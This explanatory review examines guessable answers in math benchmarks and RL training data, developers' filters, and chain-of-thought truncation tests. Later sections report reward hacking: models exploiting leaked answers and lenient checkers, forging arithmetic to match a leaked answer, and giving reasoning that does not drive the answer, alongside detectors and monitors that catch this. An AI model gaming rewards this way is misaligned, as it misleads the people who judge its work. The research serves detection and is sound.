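AQuA offers five options per question, so random guessing scores 20%. *Measuring and Improving BERT's Mathematical Abilities by Predicting the Order of Reasoning* (Piekos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2021) trained BERT, an older language model, to choose an option from the question and the five options without writing any reasoning. It scored 28.3%, and a version also trained on worked solutions scored 37.0%. Some of this may come from real calculation inside the network, so neither score is a pure guess rate.

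On inspection, BERT tended to choose options that stood out, such as a number ending in zeros or a decimal among integers. For example, it solved a problem about where a plane catches up with a ship, with the options 238, 289, 200, 287 and 187. The correct answer, 200, is the only round number.

Piekos and colleagues then placed the correct option in each of the five positions and gave credit only if the model chose it every time. BERT's score fell to 4.3% and the better version's to 11.0%, compared with 0.032% for random picking. Much of their success had depended on the order of the options. But a model that chooses 200 because it is round would still pass this test, since reordering the options does not remove that cue.

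Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students, seem much harder to guess. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, as the benchmarking company Vals AI explains, so a uniformly random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, an evaluation on 45 imitation AIME problems, includes this range in its prompt.

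Actual AIME answers are not spread evenly from 0 to 999. In *aime filtered*, a collection of past problems, the answers to problems 5 to 9 of the 1983 contest are 4, 35, 57, 61 and 12. If all 1,000 values were equally likely, the chance of all five answers being below 100 would be 1 in 100,000. This makes an even distribution implausible, though five problems are too few to estimate the real one.

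The questions narrow the range further. Problem 8 asks for the largest two-digit prime factor of a very large number. There are only 21 two-digit primes, so a random guess among them is right 4.76% of the time, the same rate as for MATH's small integers. Problem 6 asks for the remainder when 6⁸³ + 8⁸³ is divided by 49. Since 6 is one less than 7 and 8 is one more, the sum must be a multiple of 7, which leaves only seven of the 49 possible remainders. A policy that works this out and then guesses is right 14.3% of the time.

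GSM8K, a set of about 8,800 grade-school word problems, has positive integers as answers, according to *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026). Positive integers have no upper limit, so the format alone does not imply a particular guess rate, but the details of a problem often limit the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) quotes a problem about 27 unicorns, a third of them in the Scottish Highlands, which asks how many of the Scottish ones are female. The answer is clearly at most 27, even without doing the arithmetic.

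Answers are much more widely spread in *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 181 problems drawn from two larger training sets. They run from −3 to just over a trillion, with a median of 408. The benchmark includes only problems with integer answers and excludes multiple-choice questions.

The way the problems were selected probably contributed to this spread. The filter kept a problem only if at least one of 21 models failed it in all 1,024 attempts. A model that guesses the right answer once in 100 attempts on average has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of failing that many times in a row, while one that guesses it once in 10,000 has a 90% chance. The filter therefore favours problems with rare answers, though it was meant to find difficult ones. The wide spread among the selected problems is not evidence that answers in the source datasets are equally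 hard to guess.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) includes an account of setting problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced and research-level problems. According to that account, each answer must be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, so a preference for common answers doesn't help a model guess it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that large answers are only a partial defence, because a model can still reach them by memory or an invalid shortcut.

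### Why answers cluster

Problem writers usually want a solution that fits on a page and an answer that is easy to check, so they choose numbers that make equations factor and fractions cancel. Such numbers tend to produce small, tidy answers.

Answers to counting questions can cluster even when the numbers in the problems are untidy. The equation x⁴ + x² = 20 factors neatly because 20 = 4 × 5, while the solutions of x⁴ + x² = 21 involve √85. Both equations have two real solutions, as does every version with a positive right-hand side. A writer could produce a thousand versions of this counting problem by changing that positive number, and the answer would always be 2.

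Contest formats also affect how answers cluster. The solution to Problem 7 of the 1983 AIME is a probability, and the required answer is the sum of its numerator and denominator in lowest terms, which is 57. This rule turns 1/2 into 3, 1/3 into 4, and both 1/4 and 2/3 into 5, so a cluster of simple fractions becomes a cluster of small integers. More complicated expressions can instead become large integers. The solution to one MATH-Beyond problem is (60 − √750)/3, and the required answer is the sum of the three numbers in it, 813.

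People who generate new problems from old ones often preserve these conventions on purpose. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* describes a process for making synthetic GSM8K problems that includes a step in which a model adjusts the numbers until the answer is a positive integer. Hosseini and colleagues changed numbers in GSM8K questions so that each new answer differed from the old one but stayed reasonably close to it, and the distribution of answer sizes stayed similar, as they intended. Both choices keep the problems natural but also preserve much of what a guesser could exploit.

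Some unevenness appears even without a preference for tidy answers. In many collections of measured quantities, the leading digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time, a pattern known as Benford's law. Slepkov, Ironside and DiBattista (2015), in *Benford's Law*, found this pattern in the answers to exercises in two physics textbooks and one chemistry textbook. They excluded numbers without units, which make up most answers in pure mathematics, so their result does not apply directly to math datasets.

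They also tried to exploit the pattern on a bank of physics questions, most with four options, by always choosing the option with the lowest leading digit. If the leading digits of the wrong options had been evenly spread, this strategy would have scored 44% on four-option questions. It scored 24.6%, no better than chance, because the wrong options also followed Benford's law, so the leading digit didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

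### Which numbers models prefer

Language models also favour certain numbers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random integer between 1 and N and calculated the probability of every possible reply directly instead of estimating it from samples. The study covers 18 families of open models with up to 8 billion parameters. For 15 of them, Ansari could compare the base model, trained only to predict text, with the version later tuned to follow instructions.

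Tuning made the choice less even in all 15 cases. The base version of Google's Gemma-3-4b mildly preferred some integers from 1 to 30 over others, but the tuned version chose 17 with a probability of almost exactly 1 when its reply had to begin with "Answer:". The most common favourites among the tuned models were 3 for the range up to 5, 7 up to 10, 14 up to 20, 17 up to 30 and 42 up to 100. Agreement was strong only for the ranges up to 5 and up to 10. Tuned models almost never chose either end of a range, or multiples of 10 in the range up to 100.

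Whether such a preference earns any reward depends on the answer key. If a policy that guesses gives answer a with probability π(a | x), its guess rate is

Σₐ π(a | x) · P(a | x).

Each answer adds to the sum the probability that the policy gives it times its frequency in the answer key. If the answers to some kind of question were spread evenly from 1 to 30, always saying "17" would succeed once in 30 attempts on average, the same as any other guess in that range. If the answers clustered on 2, always saying "17" would do worse. The sum is largest when the policy always gives the most common answer, and it then equals g(x).

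A model asked for a random number has reason to pick one that looks arbitrary, whereas a model that cannot solve a math problem has reason to guess a number that is likely to be right. The trained model that Arora and colleagues quote guessed 2 on one problem and 1 on another, although Ansari's tuned models almost never picked 1. Two hand-picked guesses from a different model are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that training shapes a model's guesses to match the answer key. Ansari also switched off the reasoning mode of models that had one and relied mainly on a single prompt, so the models' favourite numbers might change under other conditions.

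Visual question answering offers clearer evidence that models can learn which answers are most common in an answer key. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) examined the mistakes of trained models on "how many" questions. A large portion of the wrong answers were 2, 1 or 3, the three most common right answers in the training data. Those models learned from labelled examples, not from rewards, but wrong answers could be counted the same way in mathematics. If a policy's wrong answers moved towards the most common answers in the key during training, that would be a sign of a growing answer prior.

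## Developers' reports: removing guessable problems from training

Developers can deal with clustered answers before training by dropping or rewriting guessable problems. The most detailed account of such filtering is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company Reflection's first open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download).

### Beam's filters

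Reflection gathered over a million math and science questions from public collections, vendors and its own generators, then removed many that were too easy or faulty. Of those it kept, 65% were math. Reflection warns that guessable questions can teach a model to take a guess in its chain of thought instead of deriving the answer. The chain of thought then stops growing during training, because the model "degenerates to a guess-based policy". To prevent this, Reflection removed a question if:

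- a model could guess the answer without doing the work, as with yes/no and multiple-choice questions;
- the wording offers a short list of candidate answers;
- the quantity has only a few possible values, like the rank of a matrix (0, 1, 2 or 3 for a 3 × 3 matrix);
- the answer is unusually frequent across the whole pool of tasks, like 0, 1 or π;
- a model could answer by reciting a memorised definition or formula;
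- the question accidentally reveals the answer or makes it trivial.

Both filters would probably remove the question about x⁴ + x² = 20, since an equation of degree four has at most four real solutions and 2 is a very common answer. Removing problems with common answers makes it harder to guess without reading the question. Removing problems whose answers have few possible values also guards against guesses based on the wording, such as answering 5 when a question asks for a remainder modulo 7.

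Reflection gives no threshold for "unusually frequent", no count of the questions each filter removed, and no results from training without the filters. Beam's scores kept rising as Reflection used more computing power for reinforcement learning, but they might have risen without the filters too. The warning about the chain of thought is plausible, because Alam and Rastogi saw a model drop its written reasoning after a few updates with an answer-only reward.

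### Guessing without a chain of thought

Reflection's filters are mostly based on what guessable questions look like. The team behind Kimi, a Chinese family of models, tested directly whether a model could guess the answer. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) notes that even complex problems can have simple answers that a model reaches through incorrect reasoning. The team excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. For general question answering, it also asked a model to guess each answer without a chain of thought, and dropped the question if any of eight guesses was right.

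*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) describes the same test, with small models guessing the answers, on a training set drawn largely from math and science collections. A separate filter drops questions containing words such as "How" or "Explain", because their answers may be hard to check. Applied literally, this filter would also remove every question that begins "How many", including many of the counting problems whose answers cluster.

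If a model guesses a problem correctly with probability g on each independent attempt, N attempts lead to its removal with probability

1 − (1 − g)^N.

With a guess rate of g = 5% and N = 8 attempts, the chance of removal is 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%, so about two thirds of such problems stay in the training set. The chance is 90% for g = 25%, as on a four-option question, but only 8% for g = 1%. The Kimi team reports that eight attempts remove most of the easily exploited questions. By the formula, removing more than half of them requires a guess rate above about 8%.

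The filter also doesn't lower the average guess rate if all problems are equally guessable. If g is 5% for every problem, removing a third of them leaves g at 5%. The filter helps when some problems are more guessable than others. If half of them have a guess rate of 10% and the other half zero, the average is again 5%. Filtering with eight attempts per problem then removes 57% of the guessable half, and the average among the remaining problems falls to 3%.

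The rule also removes some problems that are not guessable, because it cannot distinguish a lucky guess from an answer that the model worked out in its activations, without writing anything. If the model can solve an easy problem this way 30% of the time, the rule has a 94% chance of removing it. Using more attempts would remove even more of these problems. Removing 90% of the problems with a 5% guess rate would take 45 attempts, which would leave few problems that the model can sometimes solve without writing.

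The rule also keeps problems that become guessable after a little work. In the AIME problem about the remainder when 6⁸³ + 8⁸³ is divided by 49, a blind guess is right 2% of the time, so the rule would have only a 15% chance of dropping the problem. But a policy that can write out some work first can narrow the 49 possible remainders to seven before it guesses.

Guesses can also change during training. Ansari found that a model asked for a random number may strongly favour 17. If the model used for filtering also guessed that way on math problems, it would fail to remove many guessable problems whose answer is 2, and the policy could later learn to guess 2 because it earns reward. The Kimi team's sampling method would give such problems extra weight, because it picks problems in proportion to their failure rate. A problem the policy solves 10% of the time comes up nine times as often as one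 it solves 90% of the time, and lucky guesses usually make up a larger share of the successes on the harder problem.

### Rewriting questions and answers

Many developers exclude multiple-choice and true/false questions, as *Ring-lite* (2025) and *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describe. This can remove a lot of data. In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) started with about 643,000 problems. They used a text search and a language model to flag 117,018 as multiple-choice, 5,375 as yes/no and 949 as true/false, and removed all three kinds.

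They acknowledge that their filters are stricter than necessary. The filters flagged 1,124 of the 12,000 problems in MATH, or 9%, as multiple-choice, but Wang and colleagues found that only 0.6% of the answers in MATH's training set were choices from a listed set. Most of the flagged problems were therefore probably not multiple-choice.

To recover some of the lost material, Albalak and colleagues had a large Llama model rewrite multiple-choice questions without their options. The model then judged whether each new question had kept its meaning and no longer had a limited set of possible answers. After further filtering, 47,010 rewritten problems remained. If rewriting cut the guess rate from 25% to 5% in the earlier four-option example, the share of correct rollouts that came from reasoning would rise from 31% to 69%.

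To weed out wrong answer keys, Albalak and colleagues also required, for most problems, that a model reach the listed answer at least once. For problems from several of the sources, an 8-billion-parameter model had 64 attempts and a much larger one had five to eight. If the smaller model cannot solve a problem and each guess has a 5% chance of being right, the problem passes 96% of the time on those 64 attempts alone. With a 0.1% chance, it passes 6% of the time. Among the hardest problems, the check therefore favours those with guessable answers, whereas the Kimi team's rule removes a problem after a lucky success.

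*UloRL* (2025) also describes converting multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions into short-answer ones to prevent guessing. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes selecting or rewriting problems to have integer answers for a different reason, so that a simple program could check the answers reliably. The resulting collection is called DAPO-Math.

Their worked example asks for the smallest possible x when x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0. The original answer key gives 11 − 2√6. A language model rewrote the question to say that the answer has the form k − m√n and to ask for k + m + n, which is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

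The original key is wrong. Completing the squares gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, so the smallest x is 11 − √72 = 11 − 6√2. But 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19, so both the correct derivation and the mistaken one earn the reward on the converted problem. The conversion happened to repair a faulty problem, but adding the parts together also discards information that the checker could have used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

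Like the AIME's answer format, the conversion can also make guessing easier, because a model is much more likely to guess 19 than 11 − 6√2. The DAPO developers did not compare training with and without the conversion. They observed that the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on separate validation problems, and attributed this to overfitting. Either learning which answers are common or memorising individual problems could contribute to this mismatch.

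Epoch AI designed its FrontierMath benchmark to avoid guessable answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* cites the benchmark's "guessproofness" requirement as an example of how benchmark creators guard against guesswork. Answers that are hard to guess can still leak. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, although a verbal agreement barred it from training on them. Epoch AI held back 50 problems for independent evaluation.

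### Comparisons with and without guessable questions

Two sets of experiments compare training with and without answer options, though neither deals with common answers to open-ended math problems. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025) reports training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of math and general questions. Removing the options from the multiple-choice training questions raised the model's average score on seven benchmarks from 55.66 to 56.87, and its average on the two math benchmarks from 68.50 to 70.80.

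The proposed explanation is that the model could no longer earn reward by picking options at random. But one of the math benchmarks, AMC23, appears to have only 40 questions, since its reported scores are all multiples of 2.5. Two more correct answers there would raise the math average by 2.5 points, more than the whole gain. Another experiment in the same work kept the options and changed only the answer format, so that the model gave just the letter instead of the letter and the full text of the option. This made guessing no harder, but it raised the overall average by 1.20 points, almost exactly the gain from removing the options.

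Guo and colleagues tested converting multiple-choice medical questions to short-answer ones and found less benefit. They trained models on the original questions, on short-answer versions made in three ways, and on multiple-choice versions with more tempting wrong options. The table gives average percentage scores on five medical benchmarks.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
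| Original multiple choice | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options deleted | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Unsuitable questions removed, then options deleted | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Rewritten by a model | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| More tempting wrong options | 42.62 | 51.90 |

Conversion did not improve the Qwen model's scores and raised the Llama model's by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Improving the wrong options helped both models more. However, most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, which favours models trained in that format.

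Guo and colleagues also directly measured how often responses reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, which benchmark scores cannot show. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the reasoning in sampled responses, and people checked its judgments. The rate was 24.1% when questions had two options and 9.5% when they had ten. On another set of questions, more tempting wrong options reduced the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%. Making answers harder to guess can therefore make the reward a better sign of sound reasoning, at least on multiple-choice questions.

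Their training curves offer some support for Reflection's warning about the chain of thought. When each question had only one wrong option, and one that rarely tempted the model, responses became shorter than with one tempting wrong option or with all ten options. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model skipping detailed reasoning. But an obviously wrong option also makes a question easier, so the model may have needed fewer steps.

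### What filtering costs

Filters that remove guessable problems also tend to remove easy ones, and those may be what teaches a policy to derive answers. In the earlier calculation, one easy problem outweighed 28 hard ones that favoured guessing, and filtering would remove the easy one.

Some developers remove easy problems for reasons other than guessability, and *AceReason-Nemotron* describes an especially strict rule. Its developers dropped any problem that DeepSeek's R1 could answer in fewer than 2,000 tokens, since they judged that it did not require extensive reasoning, and removed some of those that took between 2,000 and 4,000. They also excluded problems with overly long or complex answers, which are the hardest to guess.

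One comparison suggests that removing easy problems from training doesn't always lower scores. In an experiment reported in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, developers removed the questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the rest. Its average score was 67.99, compared with 65.84 when trained on all the questions, and its math average was 79.50, compared with 74.95. The filter would have removed questions the smaller model had guessed correctly as well as easy ones, so removing either kind could have produced the gain. The larger model could already solve many problems, and a weaker model might need easy ones more.

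Removing problems with common answers discards useful data, including some hard problems. In MATH's training set, the ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems. If those problems were dropped, the next 90 answers would each account for about 0.4% of the remaining problems on average, which would make blind guessing much less rewarding. But the remaining answers would be larger or more complicated. *Big-Math* includes a problem that asks for the limit of 1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … as the number of terms grows. Each term n/(n + 1)! equals 1/n! − 1/(n + 1)!, so almost everything cancels and the limit is 1. A filter for frequent answers would remove this problem, even though solving it takes insight.

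A policy can also learn which answers never occur in training. If no training problem has the answer 1, every rollout that ends in 1 fails, and training makes that answer less likely. The policy could then avoid answering 1 even after deriving it correctly.

Filtering can make some questions easier to guess. Suppose a dataset includes 100 problems that each ask how many distinct real solutions an equation of the form x⁴ + bx² + c = 0 has, with c not zero. The answer must be 0, 2 or 4. If 40 equations have no real solutions, 40 have two and 20 have four, the best guess is right 40% of the time. If a filter removes the problems with answers 0 and 2 because those answers are common across the dataset, only the 20 equations with four solutions remain, and a policy can get them all right by always answering 4. Reflection's filter for quantities with few possible values would avoid this by removing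 all 100 problems. Keeping 20 problems with each answer would preserve 60 and lower the best guess rate to 33%, the minimum with three possible answers.

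## Experiments that cut or remove the reasoning

Filtering a dataset makes guessing harder but does not show whether a trained policy still guesses. A more direct check is to remove part of the policy's chain of thought and then ask for the answer.

### The truncation test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this check in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It has four steps:

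1. The model writes a full response, and the researchers note its final answer.
2. They cut the chain of thought at several points, keeping none of it, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on.
3. After each cut, they prompt the model to answer immediately.
4. They record how often the forced answer matches the original one.

Suppose a model's derivation that x⁴ + x² = 20 has two real solutions is cut off at different points, and the model must answer from what remains. If it answers 2 in 40% of attempts with no reasoning, 45% after the substitution, 80% after the factoring and 100% after the last step, the answer depends on what the model wrote. If it answers 2 in close to 100% of attempts from the start, the answer was fixed before the algebra and didn't depend on it.

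Lanham and colleagues applied the test to a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options each, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model was probably not guessing on those, since it got between 82% and 96% right without reasoning. On AQuA, it got only 28% right without reasoning and 43% with it.

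Reasoning can affect an answer without improving it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam, cutting the reasoning short changed answers more than on any other task except AQuA, yet reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

Lanham and colleagues also inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as they had under truncation. In another test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with rows of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no text to work with. Accuracy did not rise on any task, so the benefit of reasoning seems to have come from its content.

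### Forty tasks before and after training

Lanham and colleagues tested a finished model. Yu and colleagues ran similar tests before and after training with a reward based only on the final answer, so their results can show what the training changed. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. The training covered 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and problems, with 20,000 examples per task.

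Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), turns the truncation test into a single number. Let T be the number of tokens in the chain of thought, pₖ the probability of the model's final answer when it has only the first k tokens, and p_T the probability when it has all of them. Then

CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where the sum runs over every cut from k = 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

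JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

If a derivation reaches its answer halfway through, and the probability of that answer jumps from 0 to 1 there, CIR is 0.5. But if the answer is 2, and the model would have guessed 2 half the time anyway, each term in the first half drops from 1 to 0.31 and CIR drops to 0.16. The same derivation therefore scores lower when the model is likely to guess its answer. A model that derives the answer in the first tenth of its text and spends the rest checking it scores at most 0.1, even if it could not have answered without that first tenth.

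The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could recover the answer from the chain of thought. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the chain of thought and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 if not. They call this a permissive test, because a chain of thought can pass it with steps missing. The test could also be too strict when the answer is a small number. If the answer is 2, for example, deleting every 2 might remove numbers that the derivation needs.

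For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Scores that started low rarely recovered. The smallest Qwen model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, while the largest Qwen model's SR generally rose. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, the Llama model's chain of thought shrank to "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the instructions.

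Yu and colleagues then trained the 3-billion-parameter model again with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the reasoning model's accuracy averaged 0.053 lower than the direct-answer model's. On tasks where at least one measure had ended above 0.15, the reasoning model's accuracy was 0.18 higher.

Guessing a common answer would not help much with most of the tasks where reasoning brought no advantage, but it may help with counting the 1s in a binary number. For a random 27-digit binary number, always answering 14 is right about 15% of the time. A model trained to answer directly can learn to guess 14 as easily as one that reasons, so similar accuracy with and without reasoning does not rule out guessing.

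### Where reasoning became more important

CIR rose on several math tasks. In countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in power_function it calculates powers. A third task, advanced_geometry, includes finding the point where a triangle's altitudes meet. In its solution to one such problem after training, the model calculated slopes and line equations, then found where the lines crossed. An appendix describes the opposite result on this task, with the reasoning reduced to a remark about using a formula. The appendix attributes that result to the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, apparently by mistake, since the appendix is about the other models.

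These increases mostly came with large gains in accuracy. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks.

In another appendix, which has the most relevant result for mathematics, Yu and colleagues repeat the training on MATH's hardest problems, Level 5. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Guessing common answers could not have produced most of that gain, because even the most common answer in MATH's training set is right on only 2.69% of problems. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, so answer-only reward made the model rely more on its written reasoning on these problems.

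However, that reasoning was not always valid. One problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), took half of 6 × 1.5 and also got 4.5. Yu and colleagues present this response as an example of longer and clearer reasoning. A reader could recover the answer from the reasoning, and the model may well have relied on it, but the shape is wrong. CIR and SR cannot detect this kind of error because neither measures whether the steps are true.

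### Making models use their reasoning

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks with low CIR and SR, collected step-by-step solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, and, before reinforcement learning, trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. Without this training, CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning and accuracy levelled off at around 30%. With 64 or 512 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR at least 0.65. Even two or eight examples raised SR to around 0.5. With enough examples, accuracy also improved, to between 50% and 63%.

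Training had settled on answering without reasoning, but the gain in accuracy suggests that the model could have done better on these tasks by reasoning. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a policy that stops deriving answers too soon has few good derivations to learn from.

The second remedy needs no worked examples. Yu and colleagues added one of the two measures to the reward, with weights α and β:

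reward = answer reward + α · SR, or reward = answer reward + β · CIR.

A weight of 1 worked best. Each addition generally raised both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same. Because a model could raise SR simply by repeating the question in its reasoning, Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that removes such repetition, and the improvement remained.

Some of the resulting reasoning was nonsense. One puzzle asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. A model trained with the CIR reward listed made-up three-digit numbers and answered 557. A model trained with the SR reward counted 10 swaps for the string 11111000000 and then answered −1, although three swaps are enough. A language model that graded the reasoning found more concrete steps and calculations after training with either reward, but it checked only whether they were present. A made-up number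 can raise CIR if the model uses it in its answer.

### Detecting planted shortcuts

In ordinary training data, nobody knows for certain which answers a model guessed. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, avoided this problem by planting shortcuts themselves. For mathematics, they used about 24,000 problems from Big-Math. In one version of the training, the correct answer appeared before each question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. There were also two programming versions, one in which the prompt contained a working solution and one in which the checker accepted any program containing the word "else".

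Their detection method, TRACE, cuts the chain of thought at several points and forces an answer, as Lanham and colleagues did, but it records the reward instead of the match with the final answer. If R(s) is the average reward when the model keeps a share s of its reasoning, the TRACE score is the area under the curve:

TRACE score = ∫₀¹ R(s) ds.

A model that copies the leaked answer from the start scores 1. A model that earns no reward until it has written 90% of its solution, and then earns full reward, scores 0.1. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the model's average before training.

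To find out which responses used a leaked answer, Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced it with a wrong one. If the model then failed, they classed its original success as a hack. In one problem about arranging seven books, the model wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, but 48 was the leaked answer. When negative numbers earned reward, some responses worked through the whole problem and then put a minus sign in front of the result. TRACE detected these responses because the model also gave negative answers when forced to answer early.

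The researchers compared TRACE with a monitor that read each response and judged whether it really solved the problem. The monitor was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for math and a 32-billion-parameter one for code. They scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were hacks with the share of hacks that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1. In one math experiment with leaked answers, TRACE came close to 1 while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In the corresponding programming experiment, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 when only about a quarter of the math training problems contained a leak.

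The same work includes models trained on clean data, without shortcuts. The TRACE score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell as it trained on the clean math problems with GRPO. This means early answers earned less of the reward as training went on, as in the results of Yu and colleagues on hard MATH problems.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also tried to use TRACE to discover an unknown shortcut. They sorted responses into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the leaked problem numbers, but its prompt already included the information that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would find a shortcut nobody suspected.

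In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared each forced answer with the model's own final answer, so they didn't need an answer key. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model 50 GSM8K problems, with and without a hint that stated the answer. They counted the model as committed once at least four of five forced answers matched its final one. The median commitment point was 73% of the way through the reasoning without the hint and 3% with it. But on some easy problems the model committed early in both conditions, so Shen and colleagues treat early commitment as a reason to inspect a response rather than proof of a shortcut.

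### From leaked answers to guesses

These methods are well suited to detecting a leaked answer, because the model has the whole answer before it writes anything. A model that guesses may be less certain of its answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues noticed that models relied less on their chain of thought when trained on multiple-choice questions and on puzzles about who is lying, and suggested that the models were guessing from the candidate answers. They did not measure how well TRACE detects such guessing.

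Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, came closer to doing so. They trained a model on AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions from the US law school admission test, without planting any shortcut. GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning behind each correct answer agreed with the correct solution. Their own method, GRIFT, had an F1 score of about 80%, compared with about 60% for TRACE and about 40% for a monitor. GRIFT calculates how training on a response would change the model, sorts responses into two clusters by that change, and has a language model inspect 16 examples from each cluster to decide which one contains the hacks.

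TRACE was more useful than reading the responses, but far less accurate than it was on leaked math answers. Part of the shortfall may come from the labels, because GPT-5 looked for bad reasoning, which a model can also produce when it is not guessing.

Wang, Pham and colleagues then trained the model further on correct responses that each method had classed as sound. Accuracy on new questions reached 53.5% with GRIFT's selection, 50.4% with TRACE's and 48.3% with a random selection, compared with 44.3% when the original training was continued. The test had 230 questions, so GRIFT's lead over TRACE is about seven questions.

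### What an early answer can mean

An early answer may come from an answer prior, a leak, memory or correct computation that the model did not write down. In each case the final answer is likely from the start and the truncation curve is flat, so the curve alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Knowing the task can make some of them more plausible than others.

Models often compute the answers to short problems without writing out the steps. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 69% of randomly generated arithmetic problems correctly with no chain of thought. Each problem involved two linked quantities and had a single-digit answer. Random guessing would succeed about one time in ten, and the problems were newly generated, so neither guessing nor memory can explain most of the correct answers.

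Large reasoning models often reach their final answer early when a question mainly requires recall. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced early answers from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). On MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, the forced answers usually matched the final ones from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, agreement began near chance and rose as the models reasoned. The paper calls reasoning "performative" if the model keeps deliberating in writing after it has become confident of its answer. A policy could do this whether it had guessed the answer or recalled the relevant fact.

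Smaller models may settle on an answer later in their reasoning. Boppana and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's activations, and found that these succeeded earlier in larger models. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe correctly predicted the letter of the final answer 29.4% of the time, while always predicting the most common letter would have been right 26.7% of the time. The probe used only 64 tokens at a time, and one of the experiment's planned controls failed, so the result does not contradict the findings on larger models.

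Whether a model follows altered reasoning depends more on the difficulty of the task than on the type of alteration. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes nearly 29,000 continuations of altered chains of thought. On easy tasks, models ignored the alterations and answered correctly, while on hard ones they followed the text even when it was wrong. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the analysis could explain, and the type of alteration for 0.8%. A flat truncation curve is therefore weak evidence of guessing on an easy problem, but it would be more suspicious on a problem that the model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning.

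### Guesses that truncation misses

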